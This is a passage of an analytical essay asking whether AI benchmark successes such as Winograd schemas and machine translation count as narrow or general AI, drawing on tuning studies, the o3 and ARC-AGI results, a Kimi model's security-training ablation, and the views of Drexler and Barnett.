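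Tuning made a bigger difference to a smaller model in the same study. Nemotron-3-Nano uses 3 billion weights to process each token, compared with 55 billion for Ultra. Tuning raised its score on the 2025 contest from 21.7% to 48.5%, higher than the untuned Ultra's. On another programming test, the tuned Nano scored 71.6%, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the general model that wrote the solutions it was trained on.

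GLM-5.2's higher score doesn't show that Nano succeeded through general ability. The researchers tested Nano on the 2025 contest before tuning it, and it scored 21.7%, less than half its final score. Nano was already a general assistant with a lot of post-training at that point, so 21.7% isn't the score of a model fresh from pretraining.

### What the two versions of o3 had practiced

A model's name doesn't show what it was trained on. The o3 preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with much more computation, after training on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. This wasn't cheating, because the test puzzles were different and hidden, but it makes the preview hard to describe as an untuned general model.

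OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. It had no direct training on the puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), and it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, but solving the other seven would have raised its score to only 60%.

We can't credit the whole difference to training on the puzzles, though. The released o3 was a different model that could also process images, OpenAI had tuned it for use in products, and it couldn't use as much computation as the preview. Its training data may also have included ARC-AGI puzzles from the web. To measure the effect of the training puzzles, OpenAI would have had to retrain the preview without them and test it with the same amount of computation. ARC Prize noted in December 2024 that it hadn't been able to test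 a version that wasn't trained on the puzzles.

### Giving every model the same practice

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't remove the practice a model has already had on a type of question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) instead gave every model more practice. If some models lead because of their earlier practice, their advantage should shrink when all the models get plenty.

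They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining, or choosing pretraining data by its effect on test scores. To allow for the size of each model's pretraining, they fitted this formula:

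A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point where models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. The number of interest is θ, the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same amount of pretraining.

The researchers then tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. To check their explanation, they also created the advantage themselves by tuning copies of older models on the same kinds of data, and compared the copies with the originals. The table gives θ in percentage points.

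| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tuned copies of older models against the originals | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The copies and originals after equal further practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice therefore explains almost all of the newer models' advantage at a given amount of pretraining. The newer models seem to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and memorized test questions don't seem to be the main reason for their advantage. On two other tests, they had no significant advantage when the researchers measured which answer had the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The advantage appeared when the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does.

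Checking for copied questions wouldn't catch practice on other questions of the same kind. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 test items, including GSM8K problems, to find shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The paper describes this as a way to tell real improvement from memorization. It is useful for that, but a model can practice thousands of school mathematics problems without seeing one that closely resembles a test question.

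The results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly support the argument from later models, but they also make it less useful for classifying the earlier models as general. An older model tuned on mathematics and a newer one with no separate tuning may have reached the same score in much the same way, by combining broad pretraining with practice on similar problems. If so, the newer model is also a mixed case, and its success can't show that the older one didn't need practice.

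Practice didn't replace pretraining either, since models with more pretraining still scored higher when all of them had the same practice. The formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores. The older models also needed a lot of practice to catch up. The mathematics data was about 200 million tokens, far more than a prompt or a few hundred examples, so some of the models may have learned new mathematics from it.

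### Taking practice away from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that controls its own training data can run the opposite experiment. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion weights, which it planned to let anyone download. Moonshot said on its Kimi blog that it made the model by giving the earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas.

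During this training, the model became steadily better at breaking into software. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recounts that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a number of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier adds that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but that the security tasks had clearly given it some relevant practice.

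For the public release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept the general coding tasks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aimed to preserve general coding skills. Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code it chose.

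K3 solved 33.3% of these tasks, the released version of the new model solved 81%, and the version trained with the security material solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new model therefore gained 47.7 percentage points over K3 without the material, compared with 57.2 with it. Most of the improvement apparently came from other training, and general coding is the most likely source.

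The loss looks bigger if we count failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. A model that already solves most of a test has little room to improve with extra practice, so the 9.5-point difference could understate how much it learned from the security material.

The released model also had some security knowledge. Its starting point, K3, could already exploit a third of the flaws, and Maier describes removals from mid-training and reinforcement learning but not from K3's original pretraining. A filter could also have missed some of the material in the later stages. The experiment therefore measures how much Moonshot's later security data added to a model that already had some security knowledge.

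Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that later models do well at a specialized task only because their training included undisclosed practice at it. K3.1 Pro improved a great deal even though Moonshot had removed most of the obvious practice at writing exploits. But writing an exploit is a kind of programming, and the model still had a lot of programming practice. The result shows that skill can carry over from general coding to one difficult kind of coding. Moonshot would have had to remove the coding tasks as well to find out how far training on language, mathematics and other subjects could have taken the model.

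### Which later results bear on an earlier model

The best evidence about a tuned model usually comes from testing its own base model, with several prompts so that an unfamiliar format doesn't hide its abilities. The untuned scores of RoBERTa and ALBERT are therefore better evidence about the tuned Winograd solvers than GPT-3's score is. Many of these old models can still be downloaded, so researchers could run more of these tests today.

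If the original base model is no longer available, a later one is a better substitute when it has a similar size and similar pretraining data, and we know how much it was trained on the task. Giving both models the same training on the task, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, reduces one important difference between them. This can show whether the newer model had learned anything the older one couldn't learn from the same examples, but not how well the older model would have done without that training.

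Comparing the models' mistakes would also help. *The Animal-AI Environment* recommends profiling a system's abilities with a set of related tests. For pronoun puzzles, the set could include reworded sentences and the incomplete sentences that Elazar and colleagues used. If a tuned model and a later untuned model failed on the same items, they would be more likely to have solved the others in similar ways. RoBERTa's scores on the incomplete sentences already show that it partly relied on a shortcut after tuning, and a later model's success on the complete sentences wouldn't change that.

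A high score from a much larger model with unknown training data is weaker evidence, but it can still make one explanation more likely than another. GPT-3 did much better than guessing on WinoGrande without tuning, which makes it more plausible that ordinary text contains much of the knowledge the test requires. If it had only matched guessing, we would have more reason to suspect that RoBERTa's score depended on something peculiar to its training puzzles. Only tests on RoBERTa can show whether it had learned the knowledge WinoGrande requires before it saw the puzzles.

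## How does the classification change the count of fallen tasks?

The five results can split 3 to 2 in favor of narrow systems or 4 to 1 in favor of general ones, depending on which of the four criteria we use. BERT and RoBERTa account for the whole difference, because people can reasonably classify a pretrained and then fine-tuned model as either narrow or general.

### Five results under four criteria

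The illustrative sample includes Microsoft's 2018 translator, which learned from sentence pairs, and two models fine-tuned to solve Winograd sentences, BERT (about 72%) and RoBERTa (90.1%). It also includes GPT-3, which scored 88.3% on the same sentences with only a prompt, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a general OpenAI model that had a higher average score than every specialized translator in *Hy-MT3*.

| System | How it acquired the ability | Tasks the finished system can do | Tasks developers could adapt the model to | Human work for each new task |
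|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's translator | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| BERT, tuned | Mixed | Narrow | General | Narrow |
| RoBERTa, tuned | Mixed | Narrow | General | Narrow |
| GPT-3, prompted | General | General | General | General |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, prompted | General | General | General | General |
| **Total** | 1 narrow, 2 mixed, 2 general | 3 narrow, 2 general | 1 narrow, 4 general | 3 narrow, 2 general |

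Some of these labels are debatable. All five labels in the last column would be narrow if we agreed with Kriuk that a prompt is an outside change. GPT-6.1 Sol counts as general in the first column only if OpenAI didn't single out translation during post-training, which outsiders can't check.

The tuned Winograd solvers might also count as "mixed" in what they can do. Kocijan and colleagues warn that a tuned model may "know" that small objects fit into large containers when it resolves a pronoun, but be unable to use that fact for anything else. But RoBERTa did well on a test of causes and effects after fine-tuning only on pronoun puzzles, so its tuning hadn't confined it to a single task.

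Three of the five results come from one test, and a different selection would give different totals. For example, adding the programs that mastered checkers, chess and Go, which are narrow by all four criteria, would make the count 6 to 2 for narrow if we classify systems by what they can do when finished, and 4 to 4 if we classify them by adaptability. Kocijan and colleagues would probably object, because in their view researchers didn't think these games were essential to building an intelligent agent. After all, nearly everyone can work out what "it" refers to, including the majority who are bad at chess.

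### Which successes to count

Counting each system separately gives extra weight to the test researchers tried most often. In their history of the Winograd challenge, Kocijan and colleagues list eleven systems based on language models with scores on the 273 sentences. Six were fine-tuned on pronoun puzzles, four were not, and one searched the internet. If we counted all eleven, the total would mostly reflect work on one benchmark.

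Counting tasks leaves only two entries, translation and Winograd schemas, but each has systems of more than one type, so we have to choose one system to represent each task. We classify the chosen systems here by what they can do once finished. If we choose the first system to pass each task, Microsoft's translator represents translation and RoBERTa represents the schemas, and the total is 2 to 0 for narrow. If we choose the best of the five systems on each task, the total is 1 to 1, because GPT-6.1 Sol replaces Microsoft's translator but RoBERTa, which scored higher than GPT-3, stays.

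"Best" also depends on how much computing we allow. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's specialized model averaged 88.5 across four translation tests, slightly ahead of the best general model without reasoning, Qwen3.8-Max, at 88.0. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 92.1 with reasoning. Reasoning typically takes several times as much computing per translation, and sometimes more than ten times as much. The specialist might sensibly be considered the best system for a company that translates millions of product listings, but perhaps not for a publisher with one difficult novel.

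For testing the old belief, though, it doesn't matter much which system was first or best. If a task is AI-complete, no narrow method can do it, so one narrow method that really did the task would refute the claim that it is AI-complete, even if general models later did it better.

The count also depends on what score counts as passing. Human scores could set the bar, but Kocijan and colleagues list one study that found 92.1% on about half of the 273 sentences and another that gives 86.5% for the full set. The second figure appears in a footnote that doesn't explain how the researchers got it. GPT-3 and RoBERTa would both pass at 86.5%, only RoBERTa would pass at 90%, and neither would pass at 92%. RoBERTa got just five more sentences right than GPT-3, so a 90% bar would make the count depend heavily on those five sentences.

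Even a perfect score might not mean the task had fallen. Kocijan and colleagues no longer regard the schemas as an adequate test of common sense, and point out that the schemas don't even cover every way people use pronouns. In "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", nothing earlier in the sentence names the people "they" refers to, and the schemas contain no cases like this. Only one schema requires reasoning about what one person thinks another person believes.

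Microsoft's translator has a similar problem, because professional translators preferred human versions when they saw whole documents. If we count only systems that did the whole task people had in mind, only one of the five, GPT-6.1 Sol, has a reasonable claim, and that claim is open to dispute.

The table shows how these choices change the totals. Each entry gives the number of narrow, mixed and general systems, in that order.

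| Which results count | How it acquired the ability | Tasks the finished system can do | Tasks developers could adapt the model to | Human work for each new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1–2–2 | 3–0–2 | 1–0–4 | 3–0–2 |
| Winograd score of at least 86.5% | 1–1–2 | 2–0–2 | 1–0–3 | 2–0–2 |
| Winograd score of at least 90% | 1–1–1 | 2–0–1 | 1–0–2 | 2–0–1 |
| Winograd score of at least 92% | 1–0–1 | 1–0–1 | 1–0–1 | 1–0–1 |
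| First system to pass each task | 1–1–0 | 2–0–0 | 1–0–1 | 2–0–0 |
| Best of the five on each task | 0–1–1 | 1–0–1 | 0–0–2 | 1–0–1 |
| Whole task only | 0–0–1 | 0–0–1 | 0–0–1 | 0–0–1 |

The four criteria disagree only in rows that include a tuned model. Requiring a system to do the whole task removes every narrow entry. This supports the general reading, but only one entry remains, which is too few to show a pattern.

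### Fractions or a mixed column

The criterion most relevant to AI-completeness is how a system acquired its ability. Two of the five systems are mixed by this criterion, and there are several ways to score those two.

| Scoring rule | Narrow | Mixed | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count mixed systems as narrow | 3 | – | 2 |
| Count mixed systems as general | 1 | – | 4 |
| Give each side half | 2 | – | 3 |
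| Divide credit by the order of training | 1.85 | – | 3.15 |
| Divide credit by the Shapley value | 1.42 | – | 3.58 |
| Use a separate column | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All-or-nothing labels are simple, but the count depends entirely on how we label the two mixed systems. Counting each mixed system as half narrow and half general avoids that choice, but it gives the same totals as a record with two clearly narrow systems and three clearly general ones, even though only one of these five systems was clearly narrow.

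The decimal figures are less precise than they look. Dividing credit by the order of training attributes about 56% of BERT's points above chance and 60% of RoBERTa's to pretraining. The Shapley value attributes 78% and 80%, assuming that tuning alone would have left the models at chance. Nobody has tested that assumption, and RoBERTa's score before tuning comes from an experiment in which the question was posed differently. Both methods also count everything a model gained from pretraining as general.

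A separate column is the best option for this sample because it shows how much of the total is in dispute. The column will be less useful if most new systems end up in it. If OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Sol a lot of translation practice, for example, the total would be 1–3–1, and the "mixed" label would cover both a BERT model that only chooses between two nouns and an assistant that can do thousands of jobs. A count of recent systems would need to record both the label and how broad each stage of training was.

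### Many services or a few general models

A narrow entry matters most to people who hope that specialized AI can provide most of what they want from general AI. Drexler (2019) described such a future, called comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Developers keep adding systems that each do a particular job, such as translating text or designing engines, and some of these systems help develop new ones. The collection can eventually do almost anything, so it has general intelligence, but no single system in it needs to have it.

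Drexler used translation as a main example. A translation service takes in text and puts out text, and then the job is over. It doesn't need the ability to build other AI systems or plan for the future. It could still benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry or engineering. If developers optimized it for quality and efficiency, it would apply that knowledge only to translating.

A service in this model can therefore do a narrow job using very broad knowledge. Drexler thought that Google's 2016 translator already had "knowledge of limited kinds yet indefinite scope", because its training text covered so many subjects. Google had also trained nearly the same network on 12 language pairs at once, and it did almost as well as separate networks for each pair. Drexler expected specialized parts to share what they learned. For example, a part that translates chemistry textbooks would benefit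 from another's training on mathematics.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett read Drexler's report differently, as describing developers who train a new model from scratch for each job, starting with the jobs that need the least computing. Barnett acknowledged that Drexler may not have intended this. But about four years after the report came out, Barnett argued that it had overlooked that developers would make specialized systems by training a few general models at great expense and then cheaply tuning them for each job.

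Barnett illustrated the difference with made-up prices. Suppose that automating any one job from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a general model costs $999 billion to build, and adapting it to each job costs another $1 billion. For *n* jobs, the total costs in billions of dollars are:

separate models = 1,000 × *n*

one general model, tuned for each job = 999 + *n*

Automating one job costs $1 trillion with either approach, but automating 100 jobs costs $100 trillion with separate models and about $1.1 trillion with a shared one. If jobs were automated separately, the change would be gradual, starting with the most profitable jobs. With a shared model, Barnett expected a long period in which AI could do few jobs, followed by a short one in which it became able to do almost all of them. Only a few companies could afford to build the general models, and a flaw in one could spread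 to every product made from it.

The prices were hypothetical, but a large gap between the two costs is realistic in some cases. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimated in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ operations for the reinforcement learning that produced its reasoning model R1. They put the pretraining compute of a leading model at the time around 6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1,000 times as much. The ratio between R1's tuning and the pretraining of its own base model would be different, because this estimate uses the largest pretraining runs in the industry. ALMA, the translator made from LLaMA-2, needed additional training equal to about 1% of the original pretraining, which is still small but more than the 0.1% in the DeepSeek comparison.

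Barnett and colleagues argue that when developers fine-tune a general model on a few narrow tasks, which takes little compute, the skills it gains often fail outside the situations it was trained on. They expected developers to move to reinforcement learning across thousands of different environments, with compute budgets as large as those for pretraining. Models trained this way wouldn't fit Barnett's earlier example, because the later stage of training would cover many tasks and use a lot of compute.

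Specialized products still make sense in Barnett's account because general models cost more to run. Tencent's results support this. The largest *Hy-MT3* model uses 3 billion weights to process each token, and it beat general models that needed more than 30 times as much computing, though only when those models didn't use reasoning. It scored lower than Qwen3.8-Max (88.9 compared with 92.3) on difficult texts that required a lot of background knowledge. The Tencent team suggests that bigger models have more room to store facts. This fits Drexler's point that a translator can use knowledge of almost any subject.

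Drexler later acknowledged having expected specialized systems to provide the services, whereas language models showed that a single general technology could provide many of them. He also pointed out that generality makes specialization easier, since companies can adapt the same model to many focused roles. Drexler and Barnett therefore largely agree about what AI products may look like, and Barnett's objection is about what someone has to build first.

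### A narrow product from a general model

People who cite a tuned model as a success for narrow AI could mean that the finished product does only one job, or that building it didn't require a general model. Tuned RoBERTa supports the first claim but not the second. Microsoft's translator supports both, at least for isolated news sentences. In the five-result sample, three products are narrow by the number of tasks they can do, but only one was built without a general model.

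The difference would matter to a government that wanted to allow only specialized AI. A specialist such as Hy-MT3 would be evidence that people could still have good translation if the government banned the sale of general assistants, but not if it also banned broad pretraining. Under the broader ban, companies could keep using the tuned copies they already had, but they would need to return to something like Microsoft's method to replace them.

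However, automating a task with a general model doesn't prove that a narrow one would fail. In Barnett's own example, automating a single job costs $1 trillion either way, and the general model has an advantage only because developers can reuse it for other jobs. Narrow models could therefore become rare for purely economic reasons.

Until someone trains the same network on the puzzles from scratch, the safest entry for RoBERTa is "narrow product, general route, necessity unknown".

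### Was broad pretraining general intelligence?

A defender of the narrow reading can accept all of this and still object to calling BERT's route general. The people who called language AI-complete expected that a machine would need something like a human mind, able to reason, plan and learn new jobs. BERT learned from a broad range of text, but a network that fills in missing words is far from that kind of general intelligence.

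The Winograd record strongly supports this reply. Kocijan and colleagues say they had expected that solving the challenge would make it possible to build machines with abilities considered unique to human intelligence, but that didn't happen when RoBERTa passed 90%. Other researchers collected correct and incorrect explanations for the schemas' answers and found that models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation. GPT-3 also failed on an example of commonsense reasoning published in 1972.

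Kocijan and colleagues now think they were wrong to assume that a machine would need the same method as a person, since patterns learned from an enormous amount of text may be enough. If "general" means having human-level intelligence, at least four of the five systems in the sample are not general, and the strong form of the old prediction was wrong about the tests those systems passed.

But a system can fall well short of general intelligence without being narrow, as BERT's use across the GLUE tasks showed. The defender has shown that the test didn't require a human-like mind, but not that a method aimed only at pronoun puzzles would have been enough to pass it.

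The reply also assumes that a high score on 273 sentences counts as solving pronoun resolution. If so, RoBERTa solved it without general intelligence. But if the task was to use common sense as reliably as a person does, RoBERTa didn't solve it, and its limited intelligence is no evidence against the old belief. A defender who dismisses the Winograd result as a shallow trick can't also use it to show that common sense turned out to be easy.

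The argument is harder to make for translation, where Microsoft's narrow system matched people only on isolated sentences. The general models that now translate whole documents can also write programs and answer medical questions. They may still lack some of what earlier researchers meant by general intelligence, but they are much closer to it than BERT was.
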